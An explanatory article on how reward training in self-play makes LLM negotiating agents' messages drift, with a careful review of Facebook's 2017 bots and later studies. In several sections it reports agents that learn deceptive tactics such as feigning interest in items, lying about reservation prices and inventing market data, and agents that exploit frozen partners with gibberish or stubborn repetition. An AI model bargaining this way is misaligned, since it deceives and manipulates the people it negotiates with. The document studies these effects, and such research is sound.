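# Message drift in self-play reinforcement learning of language-model negotiators

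## What is trained in self-play negotiation, and what counts as message drift?

A negotiating agent built on a large language model bargains by writing ordinary text. Given a description of its own interests and the other side's messages, it produces the next message or a formal offer. Developers can improve the agent with reinforcement learning. They have it play many negotiations, score each result with a number (the reward), and adjust the model's weights to make the messages and offers that preceded high scores more likely. In self-play, the agent negotiates with a copy of itself. This is cheap because it needs no human partner, and it requires no examples of good bargaining.

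The reward depends on the deal, not on the wording of the messages, so the wording can change during training. Message drift is any change, caused by training for reward, in how an agent's messages are worded, what they mean or how true they are. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deal or No Deal?* that their bargaining networks diverged from human language when training updated both partners. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) argued in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* that one should expect drift from any reward that is not itself about language, such as success in a negotiation.

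### Dividing items

Two families of task supply most of the evidence: dividing a pool of items, and haggling over a single price.

The standard division game is Deal or No Deal, which Lewis and colleagues introduced along with 5,808 dialogues between human players. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has a private value for each type of item. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both. The players exchange free-text messages until one declares a deal, and then each separately enters the division it thinks they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score zero. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) adapted the game for GPT-3.5. In this version, either player can end the conversation by submitting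 a hidden proposal that lists the items it claims. The other player must then submit its own, and the two proposals must add up exactly to the pool.

Suppose the pool holds 2 books, 1 hat and 3 balls. Player A values a book at 1 point, the hat at 2 and a ball at 2. Player B values them at 3, 4 and 0. If A takes the three balls and B takes the rest, A scores 3 × 2 = 6 and B scores 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. No other split has a higher total, because every item has gone to the player who values it more. A could still gain at B's expense by also taking the hat, which would give A 8 points and B 6.

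Whether A should argue for the hat depends on the reward rule, which Liao and colleagues wrote as

R = X + λY

where X is the player's own score, Y is the partner's score and λ is a number between −1 and 1. They trained models at three settings: λ = 0 (semi-competitive, the original game), λ = 1 (cooperative) and λ = −1 (strictly competitive). Each cell below gives the reward for A, then for B.

| Outcome | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = −1 |
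|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 balls. B: 2 books, 1 hat | 6, 10 | 16, 16 | −4, +4 |
| A: 3 balls, 1 hat. B: 2 books | 8, 6 | 14, 14 | +2, −2 |
| Proposals do not match | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Getting the hat raises A's reward by two points in the semi-competitive game and lowers it by two in the cooperative one. In the strictly competitive game, the first split is worse for A than no deal. The two rewards in that game always sum to zero, so any deal that favours one player leaves the other worse off than no deal. Liao and colleagues note, citing the economics literature, that fully rational players gain nothing from talking in such a game. The average self-play reward also stays at zero however much the model improves, so they had to measure progress against a different model, GPT-4. Self-play research still uses strictly competitive games, such as the one in *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), where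 two players trade five kinds of resource and the player whose stock ends up worth more wins.

### Haggling over a price

In the other family, a buyer and a seller negotiate only the price of one item. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $2.00. These are their reservation prices, the lowest the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. The surplus, the gain that a deal creates, is the $1.00 difference.

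In each round, the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time and attach a free-text message. They have a deal as soon as the bid is at least as high as the ask, and the price is the midpoint. For example, a bid of $1.70 and an ask of $1.50 produce a price of $1.60, which gives the seller 60% of the surplus and the buyer 40%, shares they receive as rewards. If they don't reach a deal within the round limit (four or six, depending on the experiment), both get nothing.

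Haggling is also semi-competitive, since both sides lose if they fail to agree, but messages have fewer uses in it. In Deal or No Deal, honest talk about who values what can raise the total payoff. In haggling, the surplus is fixed, so apart from helping the two sides reach a deal, a message can help its sender only by changing what the other side believes or will accept. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also vary what each side knows. In some games, both players know both reservation prices. In others, one or both know only the range from which the other's price was drawn, so a false claim about one's own limit has some chance of working.

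### One round of training

Liao and colleagues used about the simplest procedure there is, and it shows the moving parts well.

1. Two copies of the model, with identical weights, receive different prompts: one contains A's values and the other B's. They exchange messages.
2. Each copy submits a proposal. A program checks whether the proposals match and computes the rewards.
3. After 500 games there are 1,000 records, one from each player's side of each game. The program computes the average reward and throws out every record that is not above it.
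4. Fine-tuning on the remaining records makes the model more likely to write what the successful players wrote. The new weights go into both seats, and the next round begins.

They ran up to ten such rounds. This is called filtered behaviour cloning because the model imitates a filtered set of its own behaviour. In the worked game with λ = 0, if the average reward that round were 7, the filter would keep B's record (10 points) and drop A's (6 points), although both come from the same conversation. The filter is very loose early on because untrained GPT-3.5 averaged only 0.4 points in the semi-competitive game, so practically any record that scored at all passed.

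Policy-gradient methods do the same thing in finer steps. After a game, every word the agent wrote gets a push: its probability goes up if the game went better than usual and down if it went worse. Lewis and colleagues used the oldest version, REINFORCE, in which the push on the word at position t has the size

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score, μ is the running average of past scores, T is the length of the dialogue, and γ is a discount of 0.95 that gives later words more weight. With μ = 7, B's words in the worked game would get a weight of up to +3 and A's up to −1. A word 20 places before the end would get about 36% of the full weight.

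Miceli-Barone and colleagues used two newer variants, GRPO and CISPO. In GRPO, the model attempts each scenario several times, 16 in their case, and each attempt is compared with the others at the same scenario. They converted the rewards to ranks first, so with no ties the best attempt gets a training score of about +1.6 and the worst about −1.6, whether they differ by a cent or by the whole surplus. Under GRPO, a word also stops contributing to an update once its probability has moved 20% in the favoured direction. Under CISPO, every word keeps contributing, but its weight is capped. Both runs included a small KL penalty, which penalises moving the word probabilities away from those of the base model.

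Filtered behaviour cloning is a crude form of policy-gradient training that in effect replaces (r − μ) with 1 for dialogues above the average and 0 for the rest. A 10-point dialogue therefore counts no more than an 8-point one if both are above average. Training also does not directly make the wording of bad dialogues less likely; that wording becomes rarer only as the model learns the wording it copies. The amount of training differs too. Ten rounds of 500 games make 5,000 games, while a single training step in the haggling study uses 1,024 games (64 scenarios with 16 attempts each). Readable messages under filtered behaviour cloning are therefore only modest evidence that messages would stay readable in a long policy-gradient run.

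### Who sits in the other seat

"Self-play" covers arrangements that ought to have quite different effects on language.

The partner can be a copy of the agent that changes along with it. Liao and colleagues loaded each round's new weights into both negotiators. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had the buyer and seller share one adapter (a small set of trainable weights added to the model), which they call joint self-play.

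The partner can also be a frozen copy of the agent from before reward training. Lewis and colleagues trained one agent against a fixed network that imitated human players, and the agent started as a copy of that network. They call this self-play, though only one side learns. The buyer-only and seller-only runs in the haggling study use the same setup, with Qwen3-8B, without reward training, always playing the other role.

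The partner can also be a different model whose weights never change. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) gives an example from outside negotiation, a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. In one condition the listener learns together with the speaker, and in another it is a separate network, trained beforehand on human captions and then frozen. A partner that never changes is generally called a "fixed opponent", whether or not it began as a copy of the model being trained.

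If both partners are updated during training, they can settle on a usage that nobody else shares. A frozen partner keeps responding to English as it did at the start of training, so the agent gains nothing by inventing a code. However, the agent can learn to exploit the frozen partner's quirks. Lewis and colleagues found that their trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the frozen partner, a model trained to imitate human negotiators, than on people.

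### Four kinds of drift and how to measure them

Lazaridou and colleagues sorted language drift into structural (the message stops being fluent), semantic (it stops matching what it describes) and pragmatic (a person would interpret it differently from the trained partner). Their speaker and listener share one reward, so they have no reason to deceive or pressure each other, but negotiators do. For bargaining, it makes more sense to group semantic and pragmatic drift as drift in meaning, and to add drift in truthfulness and drift in persuasive pressure. None of these is easy to measure, because a bargaining message has no reference version to check it against. Lee and colleagues ran their experiment on translation because they needed a task where they could measure drift accurately.

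Drift in form affects length, repetition and grammar, as in the invented message "Balls me balls me, rest you, deal deal." Words per dialogue and the number of distinct words are easy to measure but ambiguous. Shorter dialogues may only mean quicker agreement, and longer ones may mean tougher bargaining. Lewis and colleagues' most aggressive agent, which combined reward training with look-ahead planning, averaged 7.2 turns with people, compared with 5.3 for the agent trained only by imitation. The number of distinct words partly depends on dialogue length, since 500 short games give new words fewer chances to appear than 500 long ones. For models that reason in writing before they reply, the measures also depend on whether their reasoning is counted. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a study of reward training in general rather than self-play in particular, Hua, Huang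 and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on both task families. Their trained agents produced less text per turn in total but sent longer messages to the other side.

Perplexity is a more direct measure of form. It measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model predicts each word, on average, as well as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Lewis and colleagues measured their agent's perplexity on human messages, which rose from 5.47 before reward training to 5.86 after. Lazaridou and colleagues instead scored the agent's messages with a separate language model. Either measure can mislead. Lewis and colleagues point out that the higher perplexity in their result may reflect a different choice of what to say rather than worse English.

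Messages can drift in meaning while remaining perfect English. For example, two copies of a model might come to use "Shall we split it fairly?" to mean "I take all the balls." In the picture game, the speaker once wrote that Mike has a hat, which was true of both pictures. A human listener could only guess which picture was meant, but the co-trained listener chose correctly, evidently because the two agents had attached some further meaning to the sentence. Cross-play measures this drift by testing an agent with partners it did not train with and seeing how much success drops. Lazaridou and colleagues restricted a speaker to captions that people had written. When training adjusted only how the speaker chose among captions, human listeners did slightly better than the trained listener (92% against 88%). When training also adjusted how both agents processed the pictures, humans did worse than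 the trained listener (88% against 96%), although the captions were still human-written.

The equivalent measure in negotiation is the share of games that end in agreement, which can fall for reasons unrelated to meaning. In Lewis and colleagues' experiments, people reached a deal with the imitation-trained agent in 76.5% of games and with the reward-trained agent in 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to hard bargaining, since people often preferred zero points to giving in. Liao and colleagues saw some deals fail because people had not read long messages to the end.

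The truthfulness of messages can change while their form and meaning stay the same. For example, the rice seller with a limit of $1.00 might falsely write, "I paid $1.80 for this myself." Researchers usually give another language model the transcripts and the true private values and ask it for a rating. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 flag any message that lied about a point value, proposed an impossible split or contradicted what the players had agreed. That count includes mistakes as well as lies, so it can fall just because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 4: 0 is an outright lie about one's reservation price, 1 is a misleading but technically true claim, 2 is withholding information without misleading, 3 is being open while still pursuing one's own interest, and 4 is being helpful even against one's own interest.

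Judges draw the line between 0 and 1 on the scale in different places. On the same set of games between untrained models, GPT-5.2 gave sellers a 0 in about 3% of ratings, GLM 5.2 in 13% and Claude Fable 5 in 25%. One of the researchers scored 20 of those games and matched Fable exactly on 56% of ratings and GPT-5.2 on 27%. But GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 ranked 16 experiments almost identically by average honesty (a correlation of 0.98), so a fall in the score after training is more reliable than the absolute score.

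A negotiator can apply persuasive pressure without saying anything false, for example by writing "This is my final offer, and I'm leaving in a minute." *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter agent that moved during training from naive bargaining to "sophisticated linguistic persuasion". Hua and colleagues counted messages with commitment phrases such as "firm" or "final offer". Between the untrained and the fully trained model, the share of these messages rose from 3% to 23% in price bargaining over Craigslist listings and stayed at 2% in Deal or No Deal. Such counts depend on the phrase list (elsewhere Hua and colleagues put the trained Craigslist figure at 13.3%), and they don't show whether the phrases influenced anyone. Testing that requires removing the messages and checking whether prices change.

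All of these measures depend on the starting point chosen. In the Craigslist task, appeals to market prices rose from 3.7% of messages to 29.6%, and some were fabricated, since the game supplies no market data. But the increase happened while the model was imitating example dialogues, before any reward training, so it is not message drift in the sense used here. It would count as drift if the finished agent were compared with the base model.

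## What happened to Facebook's negotiation bots in 2017?

The negotiation agents Facebook published in 2017 bargained in ordinary English. The invented language that made the experiment famous came from other runs, which the researchers stopped. Lewis and colleagues describe those runs in one sentence of their paper, without measurements or a transcript. Everything else known about them comes from a company blog post, interviews and press reports.

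### How the published agents learned

The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 15 cents a dialogue to play Deal or No Deal with each other, with a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The 5,808 dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, and 80.1% ended in a deal.

Lewis and colleagues then trained a recurrent network to imitate the players. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, which in this case was only 128 numbers long. The network was trained from scratch, so it learned all its English from the messages of people dividing books, hats and balls. When it negotiated in self-play, 76% of its messages were copied exactly from the training data, and most of the others were fluent English sentences.

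The imitator was a weak bargainer because it gave in too easily. To improve it, the researchers trained a copy with REINFORCE on 4,086 simulated conversations. They took two precautions to keep the copy writing in English. They used the original imitator, with its weights frozen, as the copy's partner, and after every four reinforcement updates they made one supervised update, which trained the copy to imitate a batch of 16 human examples.

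Facebook's researchers also built a planner that doesn't change the model's weights. Before each turn, the agent drafts 10 candidate messages, simulates five ways the rest of the conversation could go after each, and sends the candidate with the best average score. The planner can therefore change the agent's behavior quite a lot, although only training can cause message drift.

### How they did against the imitator and against people

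The researchers tested four agents on scenarios held out from training. Each pair of scores in the table gives the agent's average first and its partner's second, out of 10. A failed deal counts as zero except in the last column, which excludes failed deals.

| Agent | Score with imitator | Deals with imitator | Score with people | Deals with people | Score with people, agreed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
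| Imitation | 5.4, 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2, 7.6 |
| Reward training | 7.1, 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4, 7.5 |
| Planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1, 7.4 |
| Reward training and planning | 8.3, 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0, 7.1 |

Against the frozen imitator, reward training raised the agent's average score from 5.4 to 7.1 points, and slightly more games ended in a deal. Against people, the same agent scored lower than the imitator when failed deals are counted (4.3 against 4.7). Lewis and colleagues write that their reward-trained agents outperform imitation in negotiations with humans, but without planning, the reward-trained agent did so only in completed deals, and by only 0.2 points. People also scored lower against the reward-trained agent. The two sides' combined average was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 when people negotiated with the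 imitator.

Reward training changed the agents' English only a little. Perplexity rose about 7%, from 5.47 to 5.86, and a second measure showed no loss. For that measure, the researchers had each agent rank 2,083 human messages by how well they fitted a given point in a dialogue, then recorded the rank of the message the person had actually sent. The average rank was 522 for the imitator, 518 for the reward-trained agent and 844 for the planning agent, so planning moved the choice of message much further from what people write than training did. The researchers had told the human players that their partners were human, and few players seemed to notice that they were talking to bots. In a blog post of 14 June 2017, Facebook took this as evidence that the bots could hold fluent conversations within the game.

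### Habits that people did notice

People had more trouble with the agents' bargaining than with their grammar. The agents had a habit of restating the same demand, which worked on the model trained to imitate human negotiators but often made people walk away.

An agent's stubbornness could benefit the other side. In one dialogue that Lewis and colleagues print, the two sides had to divide a book, a hat and three balls. The agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. The person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent offered the balls in return for the hat and the book. The person refused and offered everything except the book, which would have given the agent 4 points and the person 3. The agent repeated its first demand, answering, "Ok. I will take the book and one hat". The person accepted, so the agent scored 10 and the person scored 6,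 twice what the person's own proposal would have given them.

The "Ok" in that reply is a mild case of another pattern, in which the agent with both reward training and planning would begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. People found this frustrating. The researchers attribute it to the human dialogues, where a message that starts this way usually comes at the end and the partner rarely bargains further. An agent that predicts replies from those dialogues will therefore predict that its counter-offer will be accepted.

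This behaviour probably came from the planner. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) looked for it in a later set of agents for the same game and found it only in those that planned. If the same was true of the earlier agents, the behaviour was not message drift, because planning does not change the model's weights.

The third habit was asking for items the agent had no use for and later giving them up. In the published example, the pool held four books, two hats and a ball:

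| | Each book (4) | Each hat (2) | Ball (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Value to the person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agent opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else, which would have given it 10 points and the person 2. The person refused, complaining incorrectly that the ball would get them nothing. The agent then asked for only the hats and offered the rest, including four books. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 points to the person's 6. Giving up the books looked like a concession, but it didn't lower the agent's score.

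Lewis and colleagues describe this as deception that the agents learned without anyone designing it, and report "numerous cases". Their evidence doesn't fully support that description. The agent never wrote that it valued the books. It would also have earned 10 points under either split, so its reward gave it no reason to leave the books out of its opening demand. The researchers did not count how often the imitator, or people, open by asking for items worth nothing to them. The agent in the example also used planning as well as reward training, so the dialogue doesn't show which produced the tactic.

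### The runs that left English

In the paper's only sentence on the abandoned runs, the researchers say they froze the partner because they had found that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". According to Facebook's blog post, the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating".

The press published the best-known sample of that language, twelve lines between two bots called Bob and Alice. The Next Web's *Facebook’s AI accidentally created its own language* (2017), dated 19 June, printed the lines. The Atlantic ran them the next day in an article that survives in a republished copy, Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). Bob's messages are similar to "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Alice's begin "balls have zero to me to me to me" and continue similarly.

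Published versions of the bots' conversation differ. On 14 July, Fast Company's design site published a two-line version, which Snopes quotes in its fact-check. This version has standard capitalisation and no rows of full stops, and Bob's line reads "I can can I I everything else", which does not appear in the twelve lines printed in June.

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Fast Company that agents invent codewords, such as repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn (*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, 2026) similarly reads one of Bob's lines, "i i can i i i everything else", as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", and calls the shorthand efficient.

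The printed exchange only partly supports this. The number of times Bob writes "i" changes from turn to turn, as it would if Bob were varying an offer, but Alice's replies hardly change, whatever Bob writes. The exchange is also long, at roughly 150 words without the full stops, about three times the length of an average human dialogue in the dataset.

In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, noted that the lines closely resemble the output of Google Translate, also a neural network, when someone feeds it nonsense. On that view, Alice's repetition is a network stuck in a loop, and the number of repeats carries no message.

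A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this sometimes still ended in successful deals, according to Nextgov's copy of the article. Those deals are limited evidence of a code, because a deal requires only that the two final entries match, and a pool of two books, a hat and three balls can be divided in only 24 ways. If both networks tended to choose the same division, their entries would sometimes match whatever the messages contained. Telling a code from a loop would require knowing whether the number of repeats predicted who got which items. None of these accounts gives the pool, the players' values or the final deal for the Bob and Alice exchange.

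### How "stopped" became "shut down"

The alarm came about six weeks after the blog post, when Fast Company asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. Its article also contained the line "Then they stopped it," according to the summary in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*. That line accurately described the experimental runs, but readers could easily think it meant the whole project.

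The Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced how the story spread. On 29 July, the website Inquisitr quoted the Bob and Alice lines in an article that mentioned Skynet, the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr the next day, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. By 1 August, several international outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut down its AI.

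Facebook had not shut the project down in a panic. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes: "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." Lewis explained that the team wanted bots that could talk to people, so when the bots misused English words, it ended those runs and changed the method. Batra made the same point on 31 July in a Facebook post that called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* reported that Batra also said researchers had for decades been publishing work on agents that invent languages. Even the journalist who wrote the Fast Company article told BOOM that, as far as he understood, Facebook had reprogrammed the bots to use English.

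In the paper, Lewis and his coauthors attribute the divergence to updating both agents. But Lewis told Snopes that in the early experiments the team had rewarded the bots only for reaching their goal, not for using good English, and that the drift appeared after thousands of conversations. The published agents were trained with a frozen partner and regular practice on human examples, and the early experiments may have had neither. The 2017 results therefore can't show which precaution kept the published agents using English.

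### Reward training without the human examples

A year later, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) at Stanford ran something close to the missing test. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, they trained agents for Deal or No Deal and for a haggling game built from Craigslist listings, for which they had collected 6,682 human dialogues. They reused Facebook's code for the word-by-word agents in Deal or No Deal, and the partner was again a frozen imitator. But they left out the supervised updates, so nothing pulled the agent back towards human messages during its 5,000 training dialogues.

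The agents came to rely on a few repeated sentences. The group trained a separate bargaining agent for each of three rewards, which were the agent's own payoff, an even outcome, and a long conversation. The three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of everything the own-payoff agent wrote and 100% of what each of the other two wrote. The own-payoff agent nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. The agent rewarded for long conversations, while acting as the buyer of a fitness tracker, told the seller that "it's in good condition condition". In Deal or No Deal, the typical agent picked an offer and then kept repeating one line, such as "i need the ball".

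People who chatted with the agents then rated their partner from 1 to 5 on whether it had shown reasonable human behaviour. The table includes a second type of agent, which learns to choose "moves" instead of words. The reward-trained agents in the table are those rewarded for their own payoff.

| Agent | Haggling: rating | Haggling: deals | Deal or No Deal: rating | Deal or No Deal: deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
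| Another person | 4.3 | 91% | 4.6 | 78% |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | 75% | 3.8 | 70% |
| Reward training, words | 1.7 | 31% | 1.7 | 33% |
| Imitation, moves | 3.3 | 84% | 3.2 | 67% |
| Reward training, moves | 2.8 | 22% | 2.8 | 38% |

So freezing the partner is not enough to keep a small network's messages normal. Unlike Bob and Alice, though, these agents mostly repeated English sentences that a person could follow, even if no person would bargain that way.

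The type of reward mattered too. In Deal or No Deal, the word-by-word agent rewarded for even outcomes got a rating of 3.2 and reached a deal in 79% of games. Most of its offers were reasonable and its partners accepted them at once, so it had few chances to repeat itself.

Yarats and Lewis ran a similar comparison and saw worse language. When they applied reward training to all of a network's weights, the agent could earn high rewards by finding "uninterpretable sequences of tokens" that the baseline network had not encountered in training. They don't say outright that the partner was frozen, but their description fits a fixed partner that responds badly to unfamiliar input. If so, an agent can earn rewards with gibberish even when no partner is learning a code with it, as long as the gibberish makes the frozen network concede.

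None of the three studies reports a run in which both partners learned while also training on human examples, so those examples alone might have been enough to keep Bob and Alice using English.

### Choosing the move separately from the words

Both follow-up studies traced the problem to the 2017 network's use of the same weights to decide what to propose and how to phrase it. Any adjustment meant to improve the bargaining could therefore also damage the English. Each study separated the two decisions and applied the reward only to the choice of what to propose.

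He and colleagues made the split by hand. Their agent has three parts:

1. A parser, made of simple rules, reduces each incoming message to a move. "How about 150?" becomes propose(150).
2. A manager, a small network, chooses the next move. It has fewer than ten kinds of move to pick from, such as greet, inquire, counter or agree, with a price or a set of items attached where needed.
3. A generator looks up human sentences that made the same kind of move in a similar context, picks one and fills in the price.

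Reward training changes only the manager. Every sentence still comes from a person, so the wording cannot decay, which partly explains the better ratings in the table. But training could still make the bargaining worse. The agent that chose moves and was rewarded for its own payoff learned to make an offer and refuse to change it, and it closed even fewer haggling deals (22%) than its word-by-word counterpart.

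In another negotiation over a fitness tracker, this one listed at $60, the agent that chose moves and was rewarded for long conversations suggested $36 in three messages, worded differently enough to pass a check for repeated sentences. It then entered $36 as a formal offer, after the seller had ruled out anything below $50.

The Stanford group blames the practice partner, as the Facebook team had, because the imitator often agrees after a few rounds of insistence, while people get annoyed. The researchers got better results when they left out reward training and gave the manager a hand-written rule: split the difference in haggling, or give up its least useful item in Deal or No Deal. Ratings rose to 3.6 in haggling, with deals in 75% of games, and to 4.2 in Deal or No Deal, with deals in 72%.

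Yarats and Lewis had the network learn its own set of moves. For each pool of items, it sorts human messages into 50 numbered codes, grouping them by what tends to follow (the partner's reply and the eventual deal) rather than by shared words. In a pool of two books, a hat and two balls, for example, "i need the books and the hat" shares a code with a sentence that offers the balls and asks for the hat and books. One part of the agent picks a code, and another turns it into a sentence. The sentence-writing part doesn't receive the agent's private values as input, so what it asks for has to come from the code. Reward training then adjusts only the part that picks codes.

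This agent's rewards rose while its perplexity on human dialogues stayed low, a sign that its language was still human-like. It sent the same message twice in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for an agent trained by the 2017 method, which used reward to update every weight and mixed in human examples. The human examples evidently did not stop that agent from repeating its demands.

People saw a smaller difference. In 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, players rated their partner's language from 1 to 5, and human partners averaged 3.85.

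| Agent | Language rating | Score with people | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation | 3.56 | 5.30 | 3.96 |
| Word by word, reward training | 3.52 | 6.01 | 3.99 |
| Codes, imitation | 3.68 | 5.42 | 3.07 |
| Codes, reward training | 3.60 | 6.26 | 6.52 |

Reward training lowered the language rating by 0.04 points for the word-by-word network and by 0.08 points for the network with codes, so these ratings provide no evidence that the codes protected the language people saw. The network with codes had the better rating before reward training, but its lead shrank from 0.12 points to 0.08 afterward.

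Reward training also raised both agents' scores with people, whereas in the 2017 paper it lowered the score when failed deals were counted. The two results may not conflict, because Yarats and Lewis don't state whether their averages include failed deals. The length of the negotiations changed most clearly. For the agent with codes, reward training more than doubled the number of turns, from 3.07 to 6.52, while players' opinion of the agent's English barely changed.

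## Why would rewarding good deals change the wording?

Rewarding deals can change the messages in at least four ways, which lead to different kinds of message drift.

### Every word shares the credit

Take the update rule that Lewis and colleagues used in 2017, with its discount of 0.95 per step. If the agent gets a deal worth 8 points when its average has been 5.5, a word ten steps from the end gets a push of

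(8 − 5.5) × 0.95^10 ≈ 2.5 × 0.60 ≈ 1.5

This formula does not depend on what the word is. If the agent wrote "well i need the hats" and "hats" is ten steps from the end, then "hats" gets 1.5 and "well", four words earlier, gets 1.2. Both become more likely in similar situations, although only "hats" is likely to have affected the division.

Over many games, the pushes on "well" should roughly cancel if the word makes no difference to the score, because it turns up in good and bad deals alike. A word that helps gets more upward pushes than downward ones. The noisier the scores, the more games it takes for this difference to show. Suppose scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a useful word adds half a point on average. Ignoring the discount, 40 uses give the useful word a total push of about 20, while chance alone typically gives a useless word a total of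 about 19, up or down. After 4,000 uses, the totals are about 2,000 and 190.

Lewis and colleagues' 4,086 simulated conversations would therefore be enough to separate signal from noise for the common words in this example. A word that appears in one conversation out of a hundred would get only about 40 uses, which is too few. Even for common words, the noise shrinks only relative to the useful signal. It still adds up to a total of 190, and the reward does nothing to push a harmless verbal habit back to where it started.

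The GRPO runs of Miceli-Barone and colleagues avoid some of this noise by comparing attempts at the same scenario, so an easy scenario doesn't raise the probability of everything the agent wrote in it. But all the words within one attempt still receive the same score.

Filtered behaviour cloning has a similar problem with small samples. Liao and colleagues found that untrained GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games, so the first round of 500 games would leave about 34 successful conversations to learn from. A phrase that occurs in one conversation out of 50 has about an even chance of being absent from all 34. If it is absent, fine-tuning would tend to make it rarer, even if there was nothing wrong with it.

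Shared credit should therefore make the form of messages drift in no particular direction, with some filler words spreading and some harmless phrases disappearing. In the translation game of *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, policy-gradient training without other constraints made the agents more repetitive and spread probability more evenly across words than in natural language. The result fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate noise from the other causes.

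### Two copies can change the code together

Suppose two players have to divide a hat and a book. A values the hat at 8 and the book at 2, and B values them the other way round. A sends one word about the hat, either "mine" or "yours", and then each player enters the item it is taking. A always takes the hat. If B takes it too, both score zero.

| How A uses the words | How B reads them | A sends | B takes | Scores |
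|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | "mine" | book | 8, 8 |
| Swapped | Swapped | "yours" | book | 8, 8 |
| Swapped | English | "yours" | hat | 0, 0 |
| English | Swapped | "mine" | hat | 0, 0 |

The reward is the same whether both players use English or both use the swapped code, so it doesn't favour English when A and B are copies of one model and both receive every update. A frozen partner or a person still reads "yours" as English, so A scores zero with either of them if it uses the swapped code.

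The same problem can arise without language. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Either rule works if both robots learn it together, but a robot that has learned one can collide with a newcomer that has learned the other.

Equal rewards make a swap possible, but they don't make it likely. To get from English to the swapped code gradually, the players would have to go through a stage where they often misunderstand each other, which costs them points. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked out when training leads to the swap in a game with two messages. Let p be the probability that the speaker uses a word in its English sense, and q the probability that the listener reads it that way. They succeed if both follow English or both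 swap, so the chance of success is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Training makes the speaker more likely to use English correctly when the listener reads it correctly more than half the time, and less likely when the listener reads it correctly less than half the time. The listener adapts to the speaker in the same way. Each one's probability of being correct changes at a speed proportional to the other's distance from 50%, so the outcome depends on the sum of the two. If the sum starts below 100%, the pair ends up with a code in which the English meanings are swapped. For example, a listener who starts out reading English correctly 70% of the time will unlearn it if the speaker starts out using it correctly 20% of the time. If both start at 95%, training takes them to perfect English.

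So in this model, a pair that starts with good English doesn't drift. The result assumes noiseless updates and exactly the same reward for both codes. Jacob and colleagues' larger experiment, in a strategy game called MiniRTS, shows what can happen when the reward favours a misreading. An instructor network picks from 500 common instructions that people had written, and an executor network controls the units. Both networks first learned to imitate people, then trained together with a reward only for winning.

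The instructions came from a fixed list, so they stayed grammatical, but their meanings changed. The executor sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so the mistake helped it win.

The trained instructor and executor won 65.7% of games against scripted opponents. When the researchers paired the trained executor with the original instructor, which imitated people, it won 48.4%. With three times as much training, the two pairings won 86.9% and 59.2%, so the gap grew from 17 points to 28. Some of that gap comes from the original instructor's weaker strategy. Most of the instructions probably kept their meanings, since 48.4% is well above the 30.3% that the two original networks won together.

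If an agent and its copy change together, the meaning of their messages should drift, possibly with no visible change in wording. The agent might then do well with its copy and badly with everyone else. Liao and colleagues saw this pattern in their strictly competitive game, where the trained models got better at reaching agreements with their own copies but not with GPT-4.

### When it pays to be informative

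Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly lower the sender's payoff, it doesn't commit the sender to anything, and the receiver can't verify it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, uses these three properties to describe language between agents. The free-text messages in Deal or No Deal and haggling have all three.

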